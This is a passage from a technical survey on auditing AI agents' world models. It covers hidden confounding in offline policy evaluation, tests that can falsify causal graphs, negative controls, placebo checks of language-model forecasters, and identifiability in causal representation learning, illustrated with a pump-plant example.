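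Even memoryless confounding can cause larger errors over longer sequences. In *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding*, Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022) constructed two environments that produce identical logs but give the same new policy different values. For Λ = 1 + ε with ε small, the difference is proportional to ε times the number of steps. They also proved that the worst-case error of several standard methods grows no faster than ε times the square of the number of steps.

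### Confounders that last

Kausik and colleagues proved that a lasting hidden variable, such as wear or a chronic illness, can make a standard evaluation method fail even if it never influenced the logged decisions (Λ = 1). In their example, the new policy's true value grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the estimate grows only logarithmically. The method treats each step as a fresh draw from the whole population, so it cannot represent a pump that runs well for a hundred shifts because it is sound.

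Persistence can also help, because an auditor may be able to infer the hidden type from a long record. If the type never changes, the auditor can group sequences that behave alike, evaluate the new policy in each group and average the results. Kausik and colleagues proved that this gives a correct estimate with enough data, provided the types behave differently in some situation that occurs often for each of them. They tested the method on the sepsis simulator with diabetes hidden from the records, and it clearly outperformed methods that ignored the hidden variable.

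An auditor can partly check whether a confounder persists from one step to the next. In *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023) show that when a confounder persists, earlier states and actions normally help to predict the next state or action, even given the current state. If wear persisted at the plant, operators would throttle a pump 68% of the time after a shift in which they had throttled it, and 32% of the time otherwise. This dependence could disappear if several effects cancelled exactly. Adding a few past steps to the recorded state can account for a confounder that persists only briefly. For confounders that last indefinitely, Bruns-Smith and Zhou advise against using their own bounds and recommend better measurements or a model of the hidden state.

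In *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Lally, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) start from one patient's record and search for the policy that would have done best for that patient, a question like the insurer's about the failed pump. In their model, the hidden variable stays fixed throughout the record, but some randomness is pure chance. If the new policy repeats the recorded action in the same situation, the model gives extra weight to what happened in the record. Otherwise it uses the least favourable transition probabilities that Δ allows. The algorithm can choose these separately at each step, which makes it more pessimistic than a fixed hidden variable would justify.

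In the sepsis simulator, rewards ran from −10 for death to 10 for discharge, and diabetes was again the hidden variable. For ten diabetic patients, the worst-case calculation predicted an average gain of 3.4 over their actual treatment, and the true gain was 7.4. For ten non-diabetic patients, it predicted a loss of 0.5, but the true result was a gain of 5.0. Results varied widely between patients. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) also allows for errors in transition probabilities estimated from a limited number of sequences.

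### Safe policies and useful ones

An auditor who demanded a guaranteed gain would have rejected the policies for non-diabetic patients, even though those policies helped. A policy that is safe under every model in a wide set may do very little. Kausik and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid on worst-case bounds with Λ = 10, and it learned to retreat to a corner from squares where it was unlikely to reach the goal in time.

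The result also depends on what "safe" means. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, distinguish between maximising the worst-case outcome and maximising the worst-case improvement on an existing policy. With Λ = 4, the pump agent leaves every pump alone under the first rule, and 25% of pumps fail. Under the second, no fixed action is guaranteed to do better than the operators, so the plant keeps them and 20.5% fail. Always throttling would reduce this to 17.5%, but the agent cannot establish that from the log. The agent also cannot copy the operators, because it cannot hear the pumps. If it throttled half of the pumps at random, 21.25% would fail.

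Better estimation can recover some of the lost usefulness. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for single decisions that uses sharp bounds, the tightest that are valid under its assumptions. In simulated data with Λ = 6, its policy reduced the average loss by 0.89 compared with choosing at random. An older robust method, which measures improvement against a baseline, reduced it by 0.40, and standard methods that ignore confounding reduced it by at most 0.18. At Λ = 2, however, the standard methods reduced the loss by about 1.3 and the new method by about 1.1. The older method tended to fall back on its baseline policy as the assumed Λ rose. Hess and colleagues have not extended the new method to sequences.

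Someone still has to choose Λ or Δ. Namkoong and colleagues recommend asking experts, such as the doctors who made the original decisions. Lally and colleagues use a form of benchmarking in which they leave out each recorded variable in turn and take the largest resulting change in the transition probabilities as the limit for the hidden variable. In their simulator, this worked well for diabetic patients but was too cautious for the others.

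Bruns-Smith and Zhou also object to setting limits on the transition probabilities directly, because they think people can judge more credibly how a hidden variable influenced past decisions. An operator at the plant could also say whether a noisy pump was still noisy the next day, which may matter more than the exact value of Λ. Developers who want to deploy an agent have an incentive to assume weak confounding, so it would be better for operators and independent safety engineers to set the limits before anyone calculates the bounds.

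### Language-model agents

Nobody appears to have applied these sensitivity bounds to language-model agents that act over many steps. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) evaluates such agents from logged sequences by simulating what a new agent would do. It addresses the difference in behaviour between the new agent and the one that produced the logs, but not hidden confounding.

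*The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) studies confounding in language-model logs. The same traits can influence which model people use and how they rate its answers, so differences in average ratings may partly reflect differences between users. Jin and Syrgkanis remove this error, rather than bound it, with a small experiment that assigns models at random and a simulator that replays each model on stored prompts. They prove that these two sources are enough to recover each model's true value, and use the large log only to reduce random error.

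Some language-model logs may need no sensitivity analysis for confounding. If a log contains everything the model received, and the model chose each action from that input alone, sequential ignorability holds by design. It can fail when people have unrecorded reasons for choosing an agent's tasks, editing its actions or taking over partway through.

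## Tests that can refute a causal model

In a sensitivity analysis, an auditor assumes an error and calculates how large it would have to be to matter. Sometimes the auditor can also find evidence that an error exists, when the data contain patterns that the causal model rules out. The two approaches are complementary, as Karlsson and Krijthe (2025) point out in *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms*. An auditor can run a sensitivity analysis on any dataset, but can refute a model only if its assumptions have consequences that the available data could contradict.

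### Independences that a graph implies

The testable implications of a causal graph come from its missing arrows. Once one knows the values of a variable's parents, the variable must be independent of everything else that it doesn't affect, directly or indirectly. Suppose the plant also logs each pump's flow and motor temperature, and the agent's graph for these is

throttling → flow → motor temperature.

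In the graph, temperature's only parent is flow, and temperature doesn't affect throttling. The graph therefore implies that, among pumps with the same flow, throttled pumps run hot exactly as often as unthrottled ones.

At the real plant, wear also heats the motor. Suppose that at low flow 50% of worn pumps and 20% of sound ones run hot, and that flow doesn't depend on wear. Four in five throttled pumps are worn, so 44% of throttled pumps with low flow run hot. One in five unthrottled pumps is worn, so 26% of unthrottled pumps with low flow run hot. With enough entries, an auditor can be confident that this gap isn't due to chance and that the graph is wrong. The gap doesn't show what is wrong with the graph, because it could come from a hidden common cause or from a valve that heats the motor directly when an operator closes it.

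The original log can't provide such a test because it only has columns for throttling and failure. The agent's graph connects these two variables, so it doesn't imply any independence that the log could contradict. Adding the temperature column makes such a test possible because the graph leaves out an arrow, and that omission can be checked against the data.

### Comparing a graph with shuffled copies

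A graph with dozens of variables may imply hundreds of independences, and some will fail even if the graph is right. A test at the 5% level should raise a false alarm one time in twenty, but the rate may be higher because no general-purpose test of conditional independence keeps its false-alarm rate at the stated level for every kind of data. *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2023) checked three real datasets for which experts or engineers had a trusted graph. The share of implied independences that failed was 8% for signalling proteins in immune cells, 22% for the services of a cloud application and 50% for the fuel consumption of cars. An auditor who rejected every graph with a failure rate above 5% would have rejected all three.

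Eulig and colleagues' solution is to compare the graph with shuffled copies of itself:

1. List the independences that the graph implies.
2. Test each one on the data and count the failures.
3. Keep the shape of the graph, but assign the variables to its nodes at random, and count the failures again. Repeat this many times (a thousand in their simulations).
4. Calculate the share of shuffled graphs that have no more failures than the original. This share is the p-value.

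The comparison is fair because every shuffled copy implies the same number of independences as the original, and they are equally hard to test.

A small p-value is good for the graph, contrary to what many readers would expect. It means that few random arrangements of the same variables fit the data as well. Eulig and colleagues call the graph falsified if the p-value is above the chosen threshold, say 0.05.

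They also check whether the graph could have failed the test, by computing the share of shuffled graphs that imply exactly the same independences as the original. If that share is above the threshold, the test cannot falsify the graph. Very small graphs therefore can't be tested this way. The chain from throttling to flow to temperature has six possible arrangements, and the two that keep flow in the middle imply the same independences, so the share is one third. For a graph of this size, the auditor does better to compare just the 44% and 26%.

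A small p-value is not the probability that the graph is wrong, and it doesn't show that any particular arrow is correct. In simulated data with complex relationships, the test falsified graphs once the number of wrong arrows reached 1.5 times the number of arrows in the true graph. In the real datasets, the threshold was half the number of true arrows. A graph can therefore pass with many mistakes. Worse for an audit, the test may miss a hidden common cause of two variables that the graph already connects, because every independence the graph implies may still hold. An agent could have a thirty-variable graph of the plant with a p-value near zero and still be wrong about whether throttling helps.

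"Falsified" also seems too strong a word for a large p-value, which means only that the test did not show the graph to be better than random. This can happen because there is too little data. With ten observations, even correct graphs of ten variables failed on average.

Eulig and colleagues argue that many graphs fail the test, though they accept that "better than random" may look like a low bar. When they ran three automated search methods on the protein data, two produced graphs that were no better than shuffled ones. The test takes under an hour for 200 variables, so an auditor who managed to extract a large causal graph from an agent could use it as a first screen. If the agent had built the graph by searching the same log for independences, the auditor would need fresh data, or at least independences that the search hadn't used.

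### Comparing sites

Karlsson and Krijthe use data from many places to test unconfoundedness, the assumption that no hidden confounder remains after accounting for the recorded variables. They assume that the mechanisms in a causal system are separate, so that knowing how operators at a plant decide when to throttle reveals nothing about how throttling affects the pumps there. If the two appear to vary together from plant to plant, a hidden variable may be influencing both.

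Suppose the company runs many plants that differ only in how many of their pumps are worn, with the same habits and failure rates as before:

| Worn pumps (not recorded) | Pumps throttled | Failure rate, throttled | Failure rate, left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32% | 17.5% | 11.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 16% |
| 80% | 68% | 28.5% | 25% |

Plants that throttle more have higher failure rates among both groups of pumps. An auditor could notice this without ever having thought of wear.

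In the formal test, Karlsson and Krijthe fit two regressions for each site. One predicts the action from the recorded variables, and the other predicts the outcome from the action and the recorded variables. They then measure how strongly the coefficients of the two regressions vary together across sites. To see how large this measure gets by chance, they resample the data, randomly reassign the coefficients of the action regression to different sites and recompute the measure, repeating this a thousand times.

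A rejection shows only that at least one of the test's assumptions is false. There may be a hidden confounder, or the mechanisms may never have been separate. For example, the company might have ordered plants with fragile pumps to throttle more often. If operators at each plant then chose which pumps to throttle by lottery, throttled and unthrottled pumps would be comparable within every plant and the local log would give the right effect, but the test would still reject. The regressions may also have the wrong form. When Karlsson and Krijthe generated data from curved relationships and fitted straight lines, the test raised too many false alarms.

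If the test does not reject, Karlsson and Krijthe suggest treating the assumptions as sound. That seems too generous, because their theorem says the test can detect a confounder only if the sites differ in how people choose actions or in how the hidden variable is distributed. A hundred plants with identical operators and equally worn pumps would pass even if pump wear were a confounder. In their simulations, adding sites also improved detection faster than adding records at each site, so enormous logs may not make up for having only three plants.

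An older approach checks whether the same action, in cases that look alike, leads to the same outcomes at every site. It worked best when there were few sites, but it raised false alarms when the sites differed in how outcomes arise. Karlsson and Krijthe also compared the methods on records of American twins born between 1989 and 1991. They treated each state of birth as a site and simulated the treatments and outcomes. Their test detected missing confounders more often than the alternatives did, and its false-alarm rate stayed below 5% when all five confounders were recorded. None of these experiments involved an AI agent, though a fleet of robots or an assistant deployed at many hospitals would produce suitable logs.

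### Negative controls

With only one plant, an auditor can look for a variable that throttling cannot affect but that would reveal a hidden difference between the pumps. Epidemiologists call this a negative control. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions from a 2010 paper by Marc Lipsitch and two colleagues, after which the term became popular. A negative control outcome must not be causally related to the action and must share the sources of bias that affect the real outcome. A negative control exposure is a variable that doesn't cause the outcome but shares the biases of the real action.

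Suppose technicians take an oil sample from each pump before the operator decides whether to throttle it, and a laboratory tests the sample for metal particles after the decision. The result is positive for 30% of worn pumps and 10% of sound ones. The log then shows

P(particles | A = 1) = 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.26

P(particles | A = 0) = 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.14

Throttling can't put metal into oil that has already left the pump. If operators had throttled pumps without regard to their condition, as the agent inferred from the log, the two rates would be equal. A gap of twelve points among 1,000 pumps is almost five standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation. The operators also hadn't seen the laboratory results when they throttled the pumps. If they had, they might have throttled pumps because of the particles, and the gap would not have been evidence of a hidden factor.

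The result also puts a lower bound on the strength of the hidden confounder. By Cornfield's inequality, something connected with particles must be at least 0.26/0.14 = 1.86 times as common among throttled pumps as among unthrottled ones. That is more than the 1.56 this ratio needs to reach to explain away the apparent harm of throttling.

Good negative controls are hard to find because they have to share the specific bias the auditor is worried about. Núñez and Matthews (2025), in *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes*, discuss a study of drugs that raise blood potassium. Patients who stay on these drugs have more blood tests, so doctors find more cases of high potassium. The study used broken bones as its negative control, but a fracture sends people to hospital whether or not anyone is monitoring them, so it can't reveal the effect of extra testing. Núñez and Matthews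 suggest using another laboratory value, such as cholesterol. At the plant, operators might inspect throttled pumps more closely and so record more of their failures. The oil sample wouldn't reveal this bias, but a broken indicator lamp might, because throttling can't cause it and an inspection would find it.

Sometimes the outcome itself can serve as the control, if it is measured before the action could have worked. Studies of covid-19 vaccines compared infection rates between vaccinated and unvaccinated people in the first two weeks after vaccination, before antibodies had formed. Any gap in that period probably came from differences between the people. At the plant, a failure in the previous week would be a poor control if it had prompted the operator to throttle.

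### From detecting bias to correcting it

Bots and colleagues distinguish two uses of negative controls. To detect bias, the researcher states in advance which bias they suspect and in which direction they expect it to shift the estimate, then repeats the main analysis with the control in place of the real variable. To correct for bias, the researcher uses the controls to adjust the estimate or recalibrate its uncertainty.

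Subtraction corrects the pump estimate only if the logged comparison has the same error for failures as for particles, and there is no reason to expect that. In the log, throttling looks nine points worse for failures and twelve points worse for particles, so subtraction implies that throttling lowers failures by three points. The true reduction is 7.5 points, which means the error for failures is 16.5 points, not twelve. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, call the assumption that the two errors are equal restrictive and probably unrealistic.

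The control outcome calibration approach, by the statistician Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen, avoids that assumption but instead assumes that knowing how a pump would fare under a given action accounts for the whole association between throttling and particles. That assumption fails badly here, because most worn pumps survive the shift and look just like sound ones. Applied to the pump log with the oil column, the formula gives a failure rate of −116% with throttling and 100% without. The negative rate is impossible, so the problem is easy to see, but if the assumption were only slightly wrong, the result might look sensible.

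Using a control outcome and a control exposure together can work much better. Say that a microphone recorded grinding noises the day before from 60% of worn pumps and 20% of sound ones, whether or not the operators later throttled them, and that nobody listened to the recordings. The noise doesn't cause failures, and it is related to the oil result only through wear. The auditor can then proceed as follows:

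1. Among throttled pumps, compare those with and without a recorded noise. The noisy ones have a failure rate 6.4 points higher and a particle rate 5.1 points higher. Each extra point of particles therefore goes with 1.25 extra points of failures.
2. Compare throttled pumps with all pumps. Their particle rate is 26%, six points above the overall 20%.
3. Remove the failures that go with those six points: 25% − 1.25 × 6 = 17.5%.

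For pumps left alone, each additional percentage point in the particle rate is associated with 1.5 more percentage points in the failure rate, and the particle rate is six points below average. The corrected failure rate is therefore 16% + 1.5 × 6 = 25%. These are the true rates, and the auditor has found them without an experiment or any measurements of wear.

The example favors the method because wear has only two levels and is the only confounder. If operators also throttled more at night, when small faults go unnoticed, neither the noise nor the oil would reflect this, and the corrected rates would be wrong. Bots and colleagues also cite a simulation study in which correction with control exposures was unreliable when the exposure or the control was measured with error. Penning de Vries and Groenwold think it may sometimes be better to accept a weaker conclusion that requires weaker assumptions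 than to attempt an exact correction. Here, if particles and failures both become more likely with wear, the auditor can conclude without an exact correction that throttling looks worse in the log than it is.

### Calibration with many controls

Another approach uses dozens of negative controls to measure how much error a type of study tends to produce. *Interpreting observational studies* (Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues, 2014) reproduced published analyses of two possible side effects: liver injury from isoniazid, a tuberculosis drug, and stomach bleeding from sertraline, an antidepressant. It then ran the same analyses on drugs that nobody believes cause those problems, 37 for liver injury and 67 for bleeding. About 5% of these drugs should have shown a statistically significant effect by chance.

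There were enough data to estimate effects on liver injury for 34 of the drugs, and 17 of those estimates were significant. For bleeding, there were enough data for 46 drugs. Schuemie and colleagues used two designs to estimate the effects on bleeding, and 33 of the 46 drugs appeared harmful under each design.

To correct for this, they treat the results for the controls as a sample of the bias in that kind of study. Let y be the logarithm of an estimated risk ratio (or similar measure) and s its standard error. If the bias has mean μ and standard deviation τ across the controls, the calibrated test uses

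z = (y − μ) / √(τ² + s²)

in place of the usual y/s. A bigger dataset shrinks s but leaves τ alone, so an estimate can no longer become significant through sheer sample size.

One of the bleeding designs had a mean bias of 0.90 on the log scale, so a harmless drug typically appeared to multiply the odds of bleeding by about 2.5. Sertraline's odds ratio of 2.2 was therefore unremarkable, and calibration raised its p-value from below 0.001 to 0.71. Isoniazid's estimate stood out from those of its controls and remained significant after calibration (p = 0.01). Calibration also reduced the number of control drugs with significant effects to 2 of 34 for liver injury, and to 5 of 46 and 3 of 46 for the two bleeding designs.

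Researchers still use negative controls to calibrate their results. In *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases*, 10 of 22 negative controls were significant before calibration. After calibration, none of the controls or the eight skin diseases were significant.

Schuemie and colleagues acknowledge that calibration probably makes researchers miss many more real effects. Calibration also depends on the choice of controls. In studies of diet, for example, they say that other foods make good controls but the last digit of a person's postcode does not, because nothing that biases the study would affect it. An auditor with a detailed log could make the same mistake by estimating the "effect" of throttling on two hundred irrelevant sensor readings. The estimates would cluster around zero, which would look reassuring but reveal nothing about wear.

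### When a control misleads

A negative control can also miss a bias because a second bias cancels it out. Suppose technicians change the oil of noisy pumps first, and the fresh oil lowers the rate of positive samples among worn pumps to 10%. Throttled and unthrottled pumps would then have identical particle rates, even though wear would still distort the failure rates just as much.

The test can also give false alarms. If operators throttled more in a dusty part of the plant, and the dust got into the samples without harming the pumps, the particle rates would differ for a reason unrelated to failures. As Penning de Vries and Groenwold stress, a biased control doesn't prove that the main estimate is confounded. The bias could even come from how people selected or measured the data.

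The test can also miss bias because it lacks statistical power. With 100 pumps in the log instead of 1,000, a test at the 5% level would detect the gap between 26% and 14% only about one time in three. With a weaker control, where 12% of worn pumps and 10% of sound ones had particles, the rates in the log would be 11.6% and 10.4%, and the auditor would need more than 20,000 pumps for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The bias in the failure rates would still be 16.5 points. Because a barely biased control can accompany a badly biased main result, Penning de Vries and Groenwold warn against reading much into a null result, even from a large study.

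Bots and colleagues want researchers to decide beforehand what would count as a null result. They cite a review of 184 papers with negative controls, in which 43.5% didn't specify the type of bias they were looking for and only 4.3% explained why the control should share that bias. An auditor who can't explain this has no reason to be reassured when a model passes the test.

### Asking a model about effects that cannot exist

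An auditor can apply the same idea to an agent's own predictions by asking the model how an action would change something that the action cannot affect. Any predicted change is an error, and the auditor can identify it without knowing the action's true effect on anything else.

In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) had a small version of GPT-4o play a grocery shopper. They varied the current price of each of 40 products from zero to double the usual price, and asked the model to fill in what it had paid for the same product last time. When the current price was higher, the model gave higher prices for both the past purchase and competing products. Changing a price today cannot change what a customer paid last month, so the model was using the current price as evidence about the store and the period.

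The error also affected the model's simulated purchases, which first increased and then fell as the price rose, whereas those of about 1,000 human respondents fell in the usual way. Describing the simulated shopper in more detail helped somewhat. Gui and Toubia recommend telling the model how the experiment works, including that the price was set from outside. This improved the results of every model they tried.

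Their result suggests that a failed control may be due to the wording of the question as much as to the model. "The pump is throttled" can mean that somebody throttled it for a reason, and a model that then predicts more metal in the oil is making a correct inference from the log. An auditor should specify that the agent throttles the pump regardless of the pump's condition. The correct prediction is then particles in 20% of pumps, throttled or not. If a model had learned from a log with an oil column and still predicted particles in 26% of throttled pumps and 14% of the others, it would be mistaking associations for effects.

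*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used placebo changes as negative controls. Eleven language models read the history of a strategy game between computer-run civilisations and a description of a change to the saved game, such as more money in a treasury, then forecast what would follow. Each real change had a matching placebo with little or no relevance to the outcome. The models revised their forecasts about as much for placebos as for real changes. Most predicted the direction of real effects better than chance, but nine of the eleven misjudged the size so badly that always answering "no effect" would have scored much better.

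Language models that predict the results of clinical trials did somewhat better. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) replaced the treatment in each trial's description with an unrelated drug, such as the allergy medicine loratadine in trials for heart and metabolic disease. The predicted benefit shrank, as it should, but in placebo-controlled trials the change met only one of the two criteria the researchers had set in advance. When the researchers left the treatment out altogether, a large model's skill score fell only from 0.570 to 0.462. Most of its accuracy evidently came from other features of the trial, which would be of little use to someone choosing between drugs.

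Changing a prompt is a less precise intervention than changing a price in a shop. *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that the same change can be written into a prompt in many ways and that a model may respond differently to each, so the change has no single well-defined effect. One solution is to vary the wording and check that the answer stays stable. Before attributing a shift in the model's predictions to faulty causal beliefs, an auditor would also want to know how much the predictions shift after a rewording that keeps the same meaning.

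A model that ignored actions would pass every negative control, so the auditor also needs questions with a known positive answer, such as whether throttling reduces flow. Hunter, Koenig and Bind call these non-null controls in *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (2025). Laboratory scientists use them to confirm that an experiment can detect an effect. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey of world models for agents, reports that most benchmarks measure output quality without checking whether a model's predictions change appropriately with the action.

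Failing a clearly worded control is much stronger evidence against a model than passing one is in its favor, because a model that answers both kinds of question correctly may still be wrong about what causes failures. For example, a language model could have learned from general text that nothing done to a pump today alters yesterday's oil sample, and still treat the logged failure rates as causal effects.

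The existing tests all treat language models as forecasters or simulators. Nobody appears to have used negative controls to audit an agent that plans with its own world model, or to calibrate such an agent's estimates against dozens of controls, so both uses are still proposals. Candidate controls would be easy to find, since an agent's log contains many measurements taken before each action. It would be harder to work out which of them share the suspected confounder, and the auditor would probably have to talk to the operators to do so.

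## When a learned model's variables match the world's

The methods described so far start from named variables. The plant's auditor, for example, knows which column of the dataset records throttling. But an agent that watches the pumps through a camera receives only pixels and builds its own variables from them. An auditor can check whether the agent has the right arrow between wear and vibration only if the agent has variables that correspond to both, and good predictions don't guarantee that it does.

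Causal representation learning is the problem of recovering the causal variables behind low-level data such as pixels, together with the graph that connects them. In the standard set-up, an unknown function g turns latent (unobserved) variables z, such as a pump's wear and flow, into an observation x = g(z), such as an image. A trained encoder f then turns x into a list of numbers, f(x). The theoretical question is how closely f(x) must match z if the model fits unlimited data perfectly.

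### Why observations are not enough

Without further assumptions, the match between a learned model's variables and the world's can be arbitrarily bad. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) notes that this is true even in the easiest case, where the latent variables have no effect on one another.

Suppose wear and flow are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. If we plot every pump as a point, with wear on one axis and flow on the other, the points form a round cloud. We can then rotate each point around the centre by half a turn for each unit of distance from it. Every point keeps its distance from the centre, so the cloud looks the same, and the two new coordinates are again independent and follow the same bell curve. But neither new coordinate is a useful measure of wear or flow.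 Among pumps with average flow, as wear rises from 0.5 to 1, 1.5 and 2, the first new coordinate goes from 0 to −1, back to 0 and then to 2. An encoder that outputs these coordinates accounts for the images as well as one that outputs wear and flow, because a decoder can undo the rotation.

A learned model can just as easily omit a causal link that exists in the world. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* shows that in a linear system, observational data can always be explained by independent latent variables. If vibration is 0.8 times wear plus a random disturbance, a model can use wear and the disturbance as its two variables and treat the sensor readings as depending on both. That model fits the readings perfectly but has no arrow from wear to vibration.

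### What interventions add

Extra structure in the data can rule out such alternatives. It can come, for example, from pairs of related observations (two views of one scene, or consecutive video frames) or from data collected before and after an intervention. Each theorem then specifies an equivalence class, the set of answers that remain possible. No data can determine whether wear should be the encoder's first or second variable, or which units the encoder should measure it in, but this ambiguity is harmless. Mixing is more serious, because a variable that combines wear with flow doesn't correspond to anything an engineer could change on its own.

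Interventions help most when they are perfect, meaning they cut a variable off from its usual causes, though they may still set it to a random value. A soft intervention changes how a variable responds to its causes without removing their influence. For example, if the encoder's second variable is vibration plus half of wear, this mixture may still look like a variable that wear influences under a soft intervention. A perfect intervention on vibration makes the real vibration independent of wear, but the mixture remains correlated with wear, which exposes the error.

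If the latent variables influence one another linearly and g is also linear, one perfect intervention on each latent variable, together with undisturbed data, is enough to recover the variables and their graph. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (2022) proved that fewer interventions are not enough in the worst case. When the variables are already known and measured, one fewer intervention is enough.

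*Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) extended the result to systems with more latent variables than sensors. The random disturbances must then be non-Gaussian, because variances and covariances alone no longer determine the answer. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023) keeps the linear latent system but allows a nonlinear g, as with a camera. One perfect intervention per variable is again necessary and sufficient, but the intervention must leave the variable some randomness, so fixing it at a constant doesn't qualify.

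Soft interventions usually leave more ambiguity, as the comparison by Ng and colleagues shows:

| Latent system | Function g | Changes in the data | What each learned variable may still mix in | What the data reveal about the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | A perfect intervention on each variable | Nothing | All of it |
| Linear | Linear | Soft interventions on single variables | Any of its direct or indirect causes | Which variables are upstream of which |
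| General | General | Many environments; several variables may change at once | Some of its causes, effects and their other causes | Links without directions, plus links between causes of a shared effect |
| Additive Gaussian noise | General | Many environments; several variables may change at once | Some of its direct causes | All of it |

The bottom row is Ng and colleagues' own theorem. It doesn't require knowing which variables changed in which environment, but the environments have to differ in enough ways. For two latent variables joined by an arrow, the conditions require at least eight environments. Even then, the learned version of a variable may be mixed with any direct cause of that variable that also directly affects everything the variable affects. Wear is such a cause if it directly affects vibration and vibration affects nothing else. An auditor with data from eight suitable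 plants could learn that the arrow runs from wear to vibration and still have a model whose "vibration" variable is partly wear.

### LeJEPA and the role of time

Few agents learn from data with a clean intervention on every latent variable. Many learn from video, where consecutive frames show nearly the same state. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns from pairs of such frames by predicting features of an observation instead of its pixels. LeJEPA is a version that trains the encoder to give related observations similar features and to make the features as a whole follow a standard Gaussian distribution. The second goal prevents the encoder from giving every image the same features.

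Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, proved that under certain conditions this recipe recovers the latent state. There must be N independent latent variables, each with a standard Gaussian distribution, and the encoder must output N numbers. The states behind two related observations must satisfy

z′ = r × z + √(1 − r²) × noise,

where r is the correlation between them, strictly between 0 and 1, and the noise is standard Gaussian and independent of z. The average squared distance between the two sets of features is then at least 2(1 − r)N, and an encoder reaches this minimum exactly when

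f(g(z)) = Qz,

where Q is a rotation or reflection. The features are therefore a linear transformation of the true state, and one that preserves all distances.

The proof splits any feature of the state into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. Between related observations, the linear part has correlation r, the quadratic part r², and the cubic part r³. If r = 0.9, a feature equal to wear has a correlation of 0.9 from one frame to the next, a feature based on the square of wear has 0.81, and an even blend of the two has 0.855. Any nonlinearity in a feature lowers its correlation between neighbouring frames, so training removes it. This is how LeJEPA undoes the twisted coordinates described above, which Klindt and colleagues used as a test case.

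Klindt and colleagues also proved that among worlds with independent latent variables, unchanging statistics and additive noise, the Gaussian is the only distribution for which every best encoder is linear. Imperfect training does less damage than a violation of the Gaussian assumption. If the features have exactly the right variances and covariances but the distance between pairs exceeds its minimum by 0.01, the total squared error in the recovered state is at most about 0.06 when r = 0.9. For nearly identical frames, with r = 0.99, the bound rises to 0.76, although in the experiments recovery was generally best when r was high.

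Data from purposeful behaviour may not meet these conditions. In a test with images of a simulated two-jointed arm, the recovered features accounted for 95% of the variation in joint angles when the angles were sampled from a Gaussian. With recordings of a trained agent moving the arm towards goals, the figure never exceeded 50%. Those recordings broke several assumptions at once, so the test doesn't show which one mattered most, but an auditor will usually have recordings of goal-directed behaviour like these.

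Whether a leftover rotation is a problem depends on the task. Klindt and colleagues proved that planning in the rotated features gives the same plans as planning in the true state if rotation doesn't change the cost, as when the cost is the distance to a goal. Rotation does change a limit on motor temperature, because the limit applies to one specific direction of the state.

*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left without disturbing a knife. If one learned variable combines the positions of both objects, the robot can't move the cup alone by changing that variable. No test of the features' distribution can detect this problem, because a round Gaussian distribution looks the same after any rotation. The method instead uses information about which observed quantities each latent variable affects, and rotates the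 features until they have as few links to those quantities as possible. Zheng and colleagues proved that this recovers the individual variables, up to order and sign, if no two variables affect exactly the same set of observed quantities and the effects don't cancel.

At the plant, pump wear might affect a microphone and a vibration sensor, while flow affects the microphone and a flow meter. The method could separate wear from flow, but not two faults that affect exactly the same sensors. Someone would also have to work out which learned variable represented wear, and whether a high value meant the pump was worn or in good condition.

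### Adding actions

LeJEPA's theorem concerns the state, but an agent that plans also has to predict what its actions do to that state. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, studied a system in which

next state = M × state + B × action + noise,

where M and B are unknown matrices. The model has an encoder, as before, and a predictor that forecasts the next features from the current features and the action. A behaviour policy, such as the operators' habits, produces the training data.

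Zhang and colleagues assume that states and actions are jointly Gaussian, that the distribution of states doesn't change over time, and that the features follow a standard Gaussian exactly. Each observation must contain the full state, and the noise must be independent of both state and action. Hidden wear breaks both conditions, because it is a part of the state missing from the observation, and it acts as noise related to the operators' actions.

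Under these assumptions, recovery depends on two margins. The representation margin compares how predictable different aspects of the state are:

representation margin = (smallest predictable share) − (largest predictable share)².

The predictable share of a direction of the state is the fraction of its variance that the previous state and action account for. The margin is the smallest share minus the square of the largest. If the shares run from 0.5 to 0.6, the margin is 0.5 − 0.36 = 0.14, and if they run from 0.3 to 0.6, it is −0.06. The largest share is squared because a nonlinear feature, such as the square of the most predictable variable, can be up to 36% predictable in both examples. When the margin is positive, every true direction of the state is more predictable than any nonlinear substitute, so training favours the true directions.

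The transition margin is action excitation, ρ, which measures how much the actions vary once the state is held fixed. With several action variables, such as valve position and motor speed, ρ is the variance of the combination that varies least:

ρ = smallest eigenvalue of the average covariance of the action given the state.

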